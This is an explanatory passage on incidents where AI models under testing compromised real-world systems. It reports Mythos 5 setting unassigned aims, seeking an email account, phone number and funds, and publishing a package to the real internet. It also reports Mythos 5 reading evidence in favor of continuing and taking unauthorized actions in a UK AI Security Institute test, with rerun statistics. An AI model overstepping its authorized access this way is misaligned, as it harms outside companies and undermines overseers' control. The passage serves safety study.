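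The incidents don't fit neatly into either kind of risk. Nobody wanted the models to attack real companies, so this wasn't misuse. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) makes the same point about a similar incident at OpenAI. But the models set intermediate aims that no operator had given them. When Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, it looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one, and finally for a provider that didn't require one. This improvising is evidence of some general agency, and it caused harm without any hidden long-term goal.

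In July, Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to failures of the harness and of procedures. After more tests, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized this in only about 1% of cases.

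Anthropic also reran the episode from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model mentioned this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it from publishing the package there.

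The configuration mistake can't explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

A harness can increase this danger even if it contains no attack plan. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. The internal research model had also lost its target before it attacked anyone else. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns every time.
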